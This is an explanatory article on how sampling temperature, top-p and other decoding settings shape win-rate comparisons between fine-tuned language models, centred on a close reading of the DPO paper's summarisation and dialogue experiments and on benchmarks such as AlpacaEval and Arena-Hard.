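# Sampling temperature and decoding settings in win-rate comparisons of fine-tuned language models

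## How a win rate is measured and what decoding settings do to it

A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a language model's response to another response to the same prompt. It is the usual measure for models that chat or summarise, because such work has no answer key. A summary of a forum post can't be marked right or wrong, but most people can say which of two summaries they prefer. Papers usually report win rates as evidence that a training method works. An early example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), reported that people preferred the summaries of a model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples, the figure was 43%.

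A gap in win rate between two models depends partly on how their text was generated. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, and a separate procedure, decoding, turns those probabilities into text. Decoding settings control how strongly this procedure favours likely tokens, which unlikely ones it rules out, whether it penalises repetition, and when it stops. Changing these settings changes a model's responses and its win rate, even though its weights stay the same. Some evaluators therefore give every model the same settings, some give each model the settings that suit it, and others test a range of temperatures, so they can reach different verdicts on the same pair of models.

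### From a prompt to a percentage

To measure a win rate, a researcher sets aside prompts that were not in the model's training data. For each prompt, the decoding program draws a response from the model, and the researcher pairs it with a second response. This is usually a reference response, which stays the same for every model under test and may be a person's summary or another model's stored answer. The researcher gives the prompt and both responses to a judge, either a person or a strong language model, and the judge picks the better response. The win rate is the number of wins divided by the number of prompts.

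Language models have largely replaced people as judges because they are cheap and agree with people fairly well. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. But its verdicts can depend on the order of the answers. When GPT-4 compared two answers that GPT-3.5 had given to the same question at a temperature of 0.7, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and its inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured whichever answer came first. Evaluators deal with this by shuffling the order or running both orders. AlpacaEval, a popular automatic benchmark, randomises the order, runs GPT-4 as the judge at temperature 0, and counts half a win where the two outputs are identical, according to its documentation on PyPI.

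In symbols, let x be a prompt, π the model and d its decoding settings. Write π_d(y | x) for the probability that the model under those settings produces response y, and q(y′ | x) for whatever supplies the opposing response. Then

W(π, d) = E[ P(judge prefers y to y′ | x) ], with x drawn from the prompts, y from π_d(· | x) and y′ from q(· | x)

where E stands for the average. With a reference response, q simply puts all its weight on one stored text per prompt. The settings d sit inside the average, so there is no single true win rate that belongs to the model and that decoding merely blurs. Each choice of d defines a different quantity. Suppose a model writes a sound answer on 70% of draws, good enough to beat the reference four times in five, and on the other 30% wanders off and always loses. Its win rate is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. A setting that stops the wandering lifts the figure to 80%,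 and the model has learned nothing.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that an evaluation based only on preference data must take the form of this average if it is to meet two requirements. First, when there is one prompt, one possible response and one opposing response, the score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the response. Second, if a model behaves like model A on some share of its draws and like model B on the rest, its score must be the average of A's and B's scores, weighted by those shares, and the same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents. The second requirement lets any evaluation be broken down into single cases weighted by how often they occur, and the first determines what each case contributes. The result is the average above, except that an increasing function h may transform the preference probability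 before averaging. In the plain win rate, h leaves that probability unchanged.

Some rival measures check how a model ranks stored pairs of responses. These measures fail the frequency condition because the model might hardly ever write those responses. For the same reason, a win rate measured under one set of decoding settings is weak evidence about a product that runs under another. The theorem doesn't help in choosing the settings, though, because temperatures 0 and 1 each define a distribution over responses, and each distribution has its own well-grounded win rate.

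### The training whose effect the win rate should show

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability the model gives to example responses to prompts. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym, and that it pushes the model to give some probability to every example in the data, including the poor ones. Unrestricted sampling from an SFT model therefore reproduces some of that poor writing.

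Preference training starts from the SFT model and uses pairs of responses in which an annotator has marked one as better. The older route runs through a reward model, a network that learns to give the better response of each pair the higher score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method, then repeatedly samples responses from the model, scores them, and shifts the model towards those that score well. The objective is to maximise

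E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward and π_ref is the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The best possible model under the objective above has a known form: it gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Turn that equation round, and the reward equals β times the logarithm of π/π_ref, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Now put this into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The prompt term cancels, and a loss remains that needs nothing but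 the pairs:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here y_w is the chosen response, y_l is the rejected one, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u). Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises this loss to raise the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, without sampling from the model during training.

The SFT, PPO and DPO objectives all use the model's probabilities at temperature 1. An evaluator who decodes at temperature 0.7 or 0 therefore measures a distribution that training addressed only indirectly.

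### The test beds

TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") is a collection of Reddit posts, each with a summary written by the poster, which serves as the reference response. Stiennon and colleagues filtered it to 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and held back about 5% for validation. More than half of the posts come from a single forum on relationships. The same researchers released 64,832 human comparisons between pairs of summaries, which became a standard source of training pairs for DPO and related methods.

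The Anthropic helpful-harmless (HH) dialogues come from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models, saw two responses at each turn, and picked the more helpful one; in a separate red-teaming task they picked the more harmful one. The data contain no human-written reference answers, so Rafailov and colleagues used the response the annotator had preferred as the reference. For each test dialogue with a single exchange, they generated a new reply and had GPT-4 compare it with that reference.

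AlpacaEval 2 tests a model on 805 instructions typical of what people typed into a public chat demo. GPT-4 Turbo supplies the reference responses, and a judge built on the same model estimates the probability that the tested model's response is preferred to the reference. The win rate is the average of those probabilities. The judge favors longer responses. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3% when it was asked to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when it was asked to be concise.

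To correct for length, Dubois and colleagues propose the length-controlled win rate. A logistic regression predicts the judge's verdict from the identity of the model, the difference in length between the two responses, and the difficulty of the instruction. The length term flattens out, so each further increase in the difference counts for less. They then set this term to zero and average the predictions, which estimates how the model would have done had both responses been equally long. Under this measure, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranges only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same verbosity prompts. Length control also raises the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

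Decoding settings also affect length, through a token limit or a temperature at which the model fails to stop. Dubois and colleagues had to guard against a way of cheating through decoding alone. A developer could cut responses short only on instructions where the model does badly, and the regression would then attribute the losses to short length and discount them. A mild penalty on the length coefficient makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first.

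Arena-Hard is a smaller and more demanding set. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, filtered 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts down to 500, most of them technical, and used GPT-4-0314 for the reference responses. The judge compares each pair of responses twice, once in each order, on a five-point scale. This gives 1,000 judgments per model, which a Bradley–Terry fit converts into a win rate. A heavy defeat counts more than a narrow one, so a decoding setting that occasionally produces a very bad response should lower the win rate more than it would under a plain count of wins.

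MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, and every question has a follow-up. One follow-up asks the model to rewrite its previous answer with every sentence starting with the letter A, so random variation from sampling in the first turn becomes part of the prompt for the second. Zheng and colleagues allow for both head-to-head judging and single-answer grading, in which the judge scores one response on its own. Single-answer grading produces a score rather than a win rate, although papers often print it in the column next to one. MT-Bench also separates models less well than some other benchmarks. Li and colleagues found that it could distinguish 22.6% of pairs among twenty leading models with non-overlapping confidence intervals, compared with 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 87.4% for Arena-Hard.

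### Greedy decoding, temperature and top-p

The simplest method is greedy decoding: take the most likely token at every step. Temperature sampling draws the next token at random instead, after a rescaling. The model gives each candidate token i a raw score z_i, and the probability of drawing it at temperature T is

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At temperature T = 1, tokens are sampled with the model's own probabilities. Sampling at any other temperature above 0 is equivalent to raising each of those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more strongly. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, which is why papers write greedy decoding as temperature 0.

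Nucleus sampling, or top-p, truncates. It keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, and rescales what remains. Take three candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

| Setting | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| T = 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| T = 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
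| T = 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| T = 2, top-p 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The last row assumes that temperature is applied before truncation, which is the common order. At T = 2 the two leading tokens add up to only about 0.81, so a top-p of 0.9 also keeps token C and removes nothing. The effect of each setting therefore depends on the other. *RainbowPO* (2024), which studies variants of DPO, uses a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.1 for every model on AlpacaEval. With top-p at 0.1, the nucleus contains only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of 0.1 or more, which is nearly always, so in practice these settings amount to greedy decoding despite the temperature of 0.7.

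In *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran Llama-2-7B-Chat through the original AlpacaEval with fourteen decoding methods. Thirteen of them gave win rates between 75.5% and 81.2%. The fourteenth gave 55.4% because the model failed to end its responses properly under that method. Among the familiar methods, greedy decoding gave 76.4%, temperature sampling 77.8% and top-p 78.0%. These differences are small, but each method was run at its best parameter value, so they show little about how much a careless choice would lower the win rate.

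Models differ in how much the decoding method affects their performance. On a set of programming problems, the pretrained Llama-2-7B solved from 7.8% to 21.2% depending on the method, and the chat version from 16.0% to 21.6%. Shi and colleagues attribute this partly to entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. On news text, entropy was 2.37 for the pretrained model and 0.52 for the chat model. When a model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, changing the decoding method has little effect on its output. The same change of temperature can therefore hurt one model badly and barely affect the other, and a comparison at that temperature will show a gap due to both training and decoding. The chat version had both supervised and preference training, so this experiment cannot separate their effects on entropy.

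### Small risks over long responses

Tokens that are unlikely at any one step can still spoil many responses, because each response samples many tokens. Suppose each step has a 0.5% chance of producing a token that spoils the response, such as a wrong name or the start of a sentence that can only end in nonsense. A response of n tokens then contains no such token with probability 0.995ⁿ, which is 79% for a TL;DR summary at the 48-token limit and 37% for a 200-token answer.

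Lowering the temperature sharply reduces that 0.5% risk per step. If a single damaging token competes with a single sound one, T = 0.7 cuts the risk per step to about 0.05% and the share of damaged 200-token answers to about 10%. At T = 0.5, about 0.5% of those answers are damaged. The reduction is even larger when the bad probability is spread over many candidates, as it usually is in the tail of a large vocabulary.

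Truncation removes the low-probability tail of the distribution. With top-p at 0.95, if the model gives 99.5% to a sound token at some step, only that token remains, so a bad one cannot be sampled. Truncation protects less when the model is unsure, because it then takes many tokens to reach a total probability of 0.95, and a bad one may be among them.

This account is simplified, since real risks vary from step to step, many errors are harmless, and a model may recover from an error or continue making similar ones. But its direction is consistent with what Stiennon and colleagues found when they varied temperature and top-p on TL;DR. Very low temperatures beat both moderate temperatures and nucleus sampling, and they used T = 0 for every model in their final human evaluations. This result may not generalise beyond short summaries. In Shi and colleagues' tests of open-ended writing, greedy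 decoding made the pretrained Llama-2-7B repeat itself. On news text, greedy decoding scored 40.1 on MAUVE, a measure of how closely machine text resembles human text, while temperature sampling scored 95.4.

### The opponent's decoding history

Reddit posters wrote the reference summaries in TL;DR, so temperature doesn't apply to them. Most other reference responses were generated by a model with some decoding procedure, including GPT-4 Turbo's stored answers in AlpacaEval 2 and every chosen response in HH. The HH responses were also selected after they were generated.

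That selection can lower a model's win rate considerably. Suppose both responses in a pair came from the same model under the same settings, and the annotator and judge are one idealised person who ranks all possible responses to a prompt in a single order without ties. If a third response is drawn independently in the same way, each of the three is equally likely to be the best, so the third beats the better of the first two with probability 1/3. A model exactly as good as the one that produced the data would therefore score 33% against the chosen responses, rather than 50%.

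A theorem of Zhang and Ranganath gives the same figure. They show that a model that has learned to reproduce the chosen responses perfectly has a win rate of 0.5 + 2V over the original model. Each of the original model's responses has some average chance of beating another response from the same model, and V is the variance of those chances, averaged over prompts. Under the consistent judge, a response's chance is its rank expressed as a fraction, so the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and V is 1/12. The chosen response therefore has a win rate of 2/3, which leaves 1/3 for the fresh sample.

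With real annotators, the fresh sample's win rate is closer to one half, because the evaluating judge doesn't always agree with their choices. If the judge agrees with the annotator on a share a of pairs, regardless of how close the two responses are, the fresh sample wins with probability (2 − a)/3. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which would give a win rate of 46%. Disagreements are probably concentrated on close pairs, where it hardly matters which response won, so the true win rate is likely somewhat lower.

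It can also be much larger. For 52,000 of the roughly 118,000 helpfulness comparisons in HH, the responses came from rejection sampling, in which the system drew several candidates, usually 16, and showed only the one that a preference model scored highest. If both responses in a pair were each picked from 16 candidates, and the preference model ranked responses exactly as the annotator did, the chosen response would be the best of 32 draws, and a plain draw would beat it one time in 33. Such perfect agreement is unlikely, but the chosen responses in HH still vary considerably in strength, and a 50% win rate against them does not show parity with the model that wrote them.

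### Fixed opponents and head-to-heads

When models are compared against a fixed reference, each gets its own win rate. Raising model A's temperature changes only A's win rate, so a reader can see which model changed. The gap between two models' win rates also depends on how strong the reference is. Doubling the odds of winning raises a win rate from 50% to 67%, but only from 10% to 18%, so weak models' win rates are close together when the reference is very strong.

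In a head-to-head comparison, the evaluator samples responses from both models and has them judged against each other. This shows more directly which model is better, but the resulting win rate depends on both models' decoding settings. Rafailov and colleagues used human judges to compare DPO at a temperature of 0.25 with PPO at 0. Changing either temperature could have changed the win rate, and the win rate alone would not have shown whose responses had changed. A head-to-head win rate also can't be reliably calculated from two win rates against a common reference. The Bradley–Terry model allows this calculation. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C about 78% of the time. However, actual judges' preferences may not fit the model.

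Bai and colleagues offer an early example of decoding settings affecting head-to-head comparisons. They had crowdworkers chat with two models at once and converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system from chess, in which a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time. Their scores for models before preference training were closer together than in the company's earlier work. They wrote that the main difference was that they had stopped using top-p sampling, though a changed pool of crowdworkers may have contributed. They had stopped because their preference-trained models gave better responses without it, presumably because those models had been trained without it. They then dropped it for the models without preference training too, so both kinds of model ran under identical settings chosen to suit the preference-trained ones.

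## The first DPO experiments across temperatures

In the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues ran each method at several temperatures and compared DPO with PPO partly at each method's best temperature. DPO's lead over PPO looks small at one end of the temperature range and very large at the other, so people who disagree about fair decoding can all find support in the results.

*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model* claims that DPO has a higher win rate than PPO when each uses its best temperature, and that DPO's win rate drops much less than PPO's as the temperature changes. The evidence for the first claim is decent, though the gap is small. The second claim is based mostly on how badly one PPO model did at high temperature.

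The researchers first tested DPO on a task that needed no judge. GPT-2-large, a small older language model, continued the openings of IMDb film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive each continuation was. The researchers drew four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, which gives six pairs per opening, and used the classifier to label the better one in each pair. Across 22 training runs, DPO earned the highest reward at every KL distance from the starting model, even against a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier's scores. DPO therefore seems to optimise its objective well, but this experiment didn't test whether people would like the resulting text. The researchers used win rates to assess that.

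### The summarisation sweep

For TL;DR, Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI. They started with a version that had undergone supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human-written summaries and trained it further in three ways: with DPO, with PPO, and with more SFT on only the chosen summaries, which they call Preferred-FT. The preference pairs came from Stiennon and colleagues and compared summaries written by a different SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues set DPO's β to 0.5, compared with 0.1 in their other experiments, and noted that they had not meaningfully tuned it.

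The first DPO experiments sampled summaries at temperatures from 0.0 to 1.0. GPT-4 compared each summary with the Reddit poster's own, with the two shown in random order. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons at temperature 0. PPO also did best at temperature 0, with 57%. Preferred-FT barely improved on the SFT model.

At high temperatures, PPO's win rate fell to that of the base GPT-J, which had no training on summaries. The researchers state only two win rates from the sweep as numbers, 61% and 57%, and show the rest in a plot.

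The sweep also included best-of-N, a method that draws N responses from the SFT model and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. Its win rate levelled off at roughly 64 to 128 draws, and DPO reached a higher maximum. At temperature 0 all N responses are the same, so comparing every method at that temperature would have reduced best-of-N to the SFT model.

Rafailov and colleagues don't state how many test posts they used, which makes the four-point gap between DPO and PPO hard to interpret. Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, a guide to training on the same data, lists 6,553 posts in the test split, so they used at most that many. If they used all of them, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.9 points, less than a quarter of the gap. With 256 posts, it would be about 4.3 points, larger than the gap. The gap would need about 1,200 posts to reach twice its standard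 error if the two models' results on a post were unrelated, and fewer if the models tended to win on the same posts, as they probably did.

### The human study

Using GPT-4 as a judge was still fairly new in 2023, so the researchers checked its judgments against people's. They chose three sets of summaries that ranged from good to bad: DPO at temperature 0.25, the SFT model at 0.25, and PPO at 1.0. They compared each set with summaries from PPO at temperature 0. The raters were volunteers, mostly Stanford students with a technical background, who compared 25 pairs each. Two people rated each pair in the DPO and PPO comparisons, and one rated each pair in the SFT comparison.

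GPT-4 judged the summaries with two prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary better covered the most important points of the post. The concise prompt also told GPT-4 to count unimportant details against a summary and said that a good summary is "both precise and concise". Both prompts required a one-sentence comparison before the verdict. The researchers added the concise prompt because, under the simple one, GPT-4 chose long and repetitive summaries more often than people did.

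| Summaries compared with PPO at T = 0 | Human judgments | Human win rate | GPT-4, concise prompt | GPT-4, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO at T = 0.25 | 272 | 58% | 54% | 47% |
| SFT at T = 0.25 | 122 | 43% | 32% | 27% |
| PPO at T = 1.0 | 199 | 17% | 12% | 13% |

On individual pairs, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. When comparing DPO with PPO, two people agreed 65% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with a person 67% of the time under the concise prompt and 70% under the simple one. When comparing PPO at the two temperatures, two people agreed 87% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% or 86% of the time, depending on the prompt.

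High agreement on single pairs doesn't guarantee an accurate win rate, because a judge's errors can all favor the same side. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often on the DPO pairs than with the other prompt, but still picked the wrong overall winner. The SFT comparison shows a bias under both prompts, since the SFT model's win rate was 43% with human judges but only 32% or 27% with GPT-4. GPT-4's judgments suggest that PPO improved the SFT model a great deal, while the volunteers' judgments suggest a small improvement or possibly none, because with 122 judgments the 95% interval for that 43% runs from about 34% to 52%.

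Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to the human ones. That reason is sensible, but the choice also helped DPO, and they based it on three comparisons, one of which was the DPO comparison.

### PPO against itself

The bottom row of the table is the paper's most useful result on decoding because it compares summaries from the same PPO model, with the same weights, sampled at different temperatures. If the temperatures had matched too, the expected win rate would have been 50%. People preferred the summary sampled at temperature 1.0 only 17% of the time, and training can't explain any of that 33-point shortfall.

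Two volunteers judged each pair, so the 199 judgments carry less information than 199 separate pairs would. The 95% interval is still only about 10% to 24% after adjusting for how often the two raters agreed, so the effect is not borderline.

The effect of temperature is also far larger than the effects of training in the same study. Lowering PPO's temperature from 1.0 to 0 was equivalent to a gain of about 275 Elo points. DPO led PPO by about 56 points, and PPO led the SFT model by about 49.

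The comparison spans the whole sweep, from greedy decoding (temperature 0) to unmodified sampling (temperature 1.0). Few evaluators would make such a large change by accident, and a step from 0 to 0.25 should matter much less. But temperature 1.0 is not an unusual setting, since it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

Greedy PPO also had faults. Rafailov and colleagues print one summary, of a post about a marriage proposal, that is reasonable until it ends in a long run of full stops, and another that repeats the question of what the poster can do to make their parents happy. Greedy decoding is known to produce such repetition, which may explain part of the disagreement between the two GPT-4 prompts, since a judge that favors long, repetitive summaries would not penalize PPO at temperature 0 for repetition that a person would mark down.

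The paper also describes a case where a model's repetition clearly came from training rather than decoding. The researchers tried a method called unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without DPO's safeguards against going too far. The resulting summaries, sampled at temperature 1.0, mostly repeated the word "when". Greedy decoding can make a sound model repeat itself, but a model that does so under unrestricted sampling has put nearly all its probability on the repeated word. The researchers left the method out of the summarisation and dialogue comparisons.

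### The claim of a higher best case

In the GPT-4 sweep at temperature 0, DPO had a 61% win rate against the Reddit posters' summaries, and PPO had 57%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates imply that DPO would beat PPO about 54% of the time. In the direct comparison, GPT-4 with the concise prompt also preferred DPO 54% of the time, although DPO was sampled at temperature 0.25 instead of 0. The match is partly luck, given how few pairs there were, but the two measurements suggest an advantage of similar size.

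People preferred DPO in 58% of comparisons. With the same allowance for repeated ratings, the 95% interval is roughly 51% to 65%, which only just excludes a tie. GPT-4 with the simple prompt preferred DPO in 47%. So DPO was probably better than this PPO model when both had a favourable temperature, but the margin was small enough that the wording of the judge's prompt could reverse it.

Better evidence comes from a transfer test. Rafailov and colleagues took the DPO and PPO models trained on Reddit posts and had them summarise news articles from CNN/DailyMail, a standard dataset with human-written summaries. They used the concise prompt with "forum post" changed to "news article". These are the win rates against the human-written summaries:

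| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| PPO | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Neither model came close to beating the human-written summaries, which is unsurprising because both were trained on Reddit posts. DPO's lower win rate is still above PPO's higher one, so DPO leads whichever of the two temperatures is used for each model. Its lead of eight to ten points is about twice its lead on Reddit posts. PPO also trained on additional Reddit posts without preference labels, which DPO does not use, but these did not help it enough to close the gap.

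It is unclear which temperature was best for DPO. The researchers report the 61% win rate at temperature 0, but they call DPO at 0.25 the highest-performing method when they explain their choices for the human study. For the news articles, they say they used the best temperatures from TL;DR and list 0 and 0.25. The simplest explanation is that DPO did about equally well at both, perhaps slightly better at 0.25. In that case, the 61% slightly understates its best result, and the human study used each method's best temperature. If 0 was better, the human study put DPO at a small disadvantage. DPO comes out ahead either way, but someone trying to repeat the "best against best" comparison would not know which temperature to use.

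### The claim of robustness

PPO was sensitive to temperature. Its win rate fell from 57% to the level of an untrained summariser in the GPT-4 sweep, and people overwhelmingly preferred its summaries at temperature 0 to those at 1.0. The human study doesn't show whether DPO was less sensitive, because the volunteers only saw DPO at 0.25. The 17% from that study measures PPO's sensitivity and has no matching figure for DPO. A fair test would also have compared DPO at 1.0 with DPO at 0.

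The results on news articles point slightly the other way. Between temperatures 0 and 0.25, DPO's win rate fell five points and PPO's fell three. DPO started with a higher win rate, but its drop was also slightly larger as a share of that rate, 14% against 12%. A difference this small could be noise, and the range covers only a quarter of the full sweep, but the result doesn't support the idea that DPO is less sensitive to temperature.

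That leaves the GPT-4 curves on Reddit posts, where PPO's sharp drop at temperature 1 is puzzling. One would expect PPO to hold up better than DPO there because PPO, unlike DPO, learns from its own samples, which are normally drawn at that temperature. Yet GPT-4 rated the trained PPO model's output at temperature 1 no better than the base GPT-J's.

The reward model may have given high scores to summaries that GPT-4 rates poorly, training may have stopped too early, or the penalty for moving away from the SFT model may have left too much probability on bad tokens. Any of these would be a fault of one PPO run, and we could conclude little from it about PPO in general. This explanation is more likely given the later results in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025), where PPO on TL;DR got worse as the temperature fell, the reverse of what happened in 2023.

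The evidence that DPO is robust to temperature is also weak. Later work, such as *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025), still finds better results at lower temperatures, but *β-DPO* (2024) reports that standard DPO's win rate dropped to 25% at temperature 1 on the same summarisation task. Rafailov and colleagues showed that their DPO model was more robust than their PPO model, but they did not have enough runs or enough PPO models to show that DPO training makes a model robust.

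### Dialogue without a working PPO model

The second large experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, another open model from EleutherAI, on the single-exchange dialogues in HH. No standard SFT model existed for this data, so the researchers made one by fine-tuning Pythia on the chosen responses, then applied DPO to it.

They compared DPO with the fine-tuned model, with the best of 128 replies drawn from that model, and with the original Pythia given two example dialogues in its prompt. Here they used the best temperature for each method. DPO matched or beat all of them, and apart from best-of-128, which takes much more computation, it was the only method to win more than half its comparisons with the chosen responses. They also tracked DPO's win rate during training at different temperatures, and its advantage over the chosen responses stayed fairly stable.

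That advantage is harder to interpret because GPT-4 judged only which reply was more helpful. In the red-teaming part of HH, the chosen response is the less harmful of two and may be a refusal. A model could therefore beat some chosen responses by helping where the annotator preferred caution, and changing the temperature would not correct for that.

There was no PPO result to compare with DPO's. The researchers tried an existing model, *ppo_hh_pythia-6B*, which a user called reciprocate had uploaded to Hugging Face in January 2023. They could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B, even though its name suggests a model about twice that size. This is strange for a model with preference training. It may have needed a prompt format that they didn't try, or it may have been a poor model. A temperature search can find a better setting for a good model, but it can't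 explain why a model fails at every setting.

Rafailov and colleagues instead used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO, reasoning that both aim for a high score from the same kind of reward model and that the TL;DR results supported the comparison. Best-of-128 gives a reasonable estimate of how good PPO could be at its best, but it is no use for judging PPO's robustness to temperature. Suppose a single reply sampled at temperature 1 has a 30% chance of going badly wrong. Among 128 such replies, at least one will almost certainly be good, and a decent reward model will discard the bad ones. Best-of-128's win rate can therefore hold steady at a temperature where a PPO model's would drop sharply.

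So the dialogue experiment supports DPO as a training method but doesn't directly test either claim about DPO and PPO. *TUR-DPO* (2026) later compared the two methods on HH with a working PPO model, which the dialogue experiment lacked, and PPO was ahead of DPO at every temperature from 0.3 to 0.9.

### Reading the sweep at a single temperature

If Rafailov and colleagues had tested their summarisation models only at temperature 0, readers would have seen win rates of 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO. They would have concluded that both methods wrote better summaries than the Reddit posters and that DPO was a little better than PPO, or at least no worse and much simpler to run, but they would have had no reason to think that PPO was sensitive to temperature.

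A comparison at temperature 1.0 alone would have put the same PPO model's win rate close to that of the base GPT-J, and readers would naturally have concluded that PPO had undone the benefits of supervised fine-tuning. DPO would have seemed better by a wide margin, and readers would probably have attributed the entire margin to its loss function.

A comparison with mismatched temperatures could have been even more misleading. If the human win rates follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO at 0.25 would beat PPO at 1.0 about 87% of the time, compared with the 58% it achieved against PPO at 0. The SFT model at 0.25 would beat PPO at 1.0 about 79% of the time, although it lost to the same PPO weights at 0. An evaluator who saw only this SFT comparison would conclude that preference training had made the model worse. Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but the estimates would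 have to be very far off to change the ranking.

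## The case for one decoding setting for every model

The simplest way to avoid mismatched temperatures is to decode every model with the same settings. The comparison then works like a controlled experiment in which the prompts, judge, reference responses, token limit and decoding settings stay the same and only the training differs. If the tuned model wins more often than the SFT model, training must be the cause.

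Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) take this approach in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*. They train small models on ranked lists of five responses instead of pairs, and compare several training objectives. Each tuned model answers the 805 AlpacaEval instructions at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), and GPT-4.1 mini compares its answers with those of the same model before preference training. Haldar and colleagues write that greedy decoding "makes differences attributable to the learned policy rather than decoding noise", where the policy is the trained model. They start from models with no instruction tuning for a similar reason, since earlier tuning could account for part of the result.

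A little algebra shows what a shared setting removes. If model 1 runs under settings d₁ and model 2 under d₂, the gap between their win rates is

W(π₁, d₁) − W(π₂, d₂) = [W(π₁, d₁) − W(π₁, d₂)] + [W(π₁, d₂) − W(π₂, d₂)]

The first bracket is the effect of decoding on model 1, and the second compares the two models under the same settings. When d₁ and d₂ are equal, the first bracket is zero.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, provide figures to try this on. They ran several models on Arena-Hard once with greedy decoding and 16 times at temperature 1 without truncation:

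| Model | Greedy win rate | Mean win rate at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.5% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 23.7% | 16.1% |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 13.7% | 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 12.5% | 12.6% |

Someone who compared greedy Llama with sampled Qwen would report a lead of 7.4 points for Llama. Running both models at temperature 1 reduces that lead to 2.3 points, because sampling lowers Llama's score by 5.1. When both run greedily, Llama is 0.2 points behind. Yi and Mistral also swap places between these two settings. The gaps within each pair are small for a benchmark of 500 prompts, but the effect of decoding clearly differs between models: sampling lowered Qwen's score by 7.6 points and left Mistral's unchanged. A shared setting therefore removes one source of error, but the remaining gap depends on which setting the evaluator chose.

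### Greedy, moderate or as trained

Greedy decoding is the most common shared setting. It needs only one response per prompt and avoids disputes over which temperature to use. Stiennon and colleagues chose it for TL;DR, and Song and colleagues note that researchers in maths and coding prefer it "to ensure fair comparisons". It is also the default on Arena-Hard, where *ConfPO* (2025), which introduces a variant of DPO, uses it for all its models. On AlpacaEval 2, however, *ConfPO* follows an earlier method, SimPO, and uses different temperatures for different base models.

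A benchmark's default decoding settings have an advantage over settings picked by a single research team. If everyone who uses the benchmark follows them, at least decoding stays constant from one paper to the next. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) evaluates small and large models "under one pipeline", but warns that its win rates are not comparable with those in other papers because it changed the judge and the opponents.

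Some researchers choose greedy decoding after finding that it gives about the same results as sampling. *EVALOOOP* (2025) tests how many rounds of writing and summarising code a model can get through before it fails. Across 13 models, the average was 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with temperature sampling, so *EVALOOOP* uses greedy decoding for its "superior reproducibility". That is sensible for an average over all 13, but the average can stay the same while some models' scores rise and others' fall, and those changes affect a comparison between two models.

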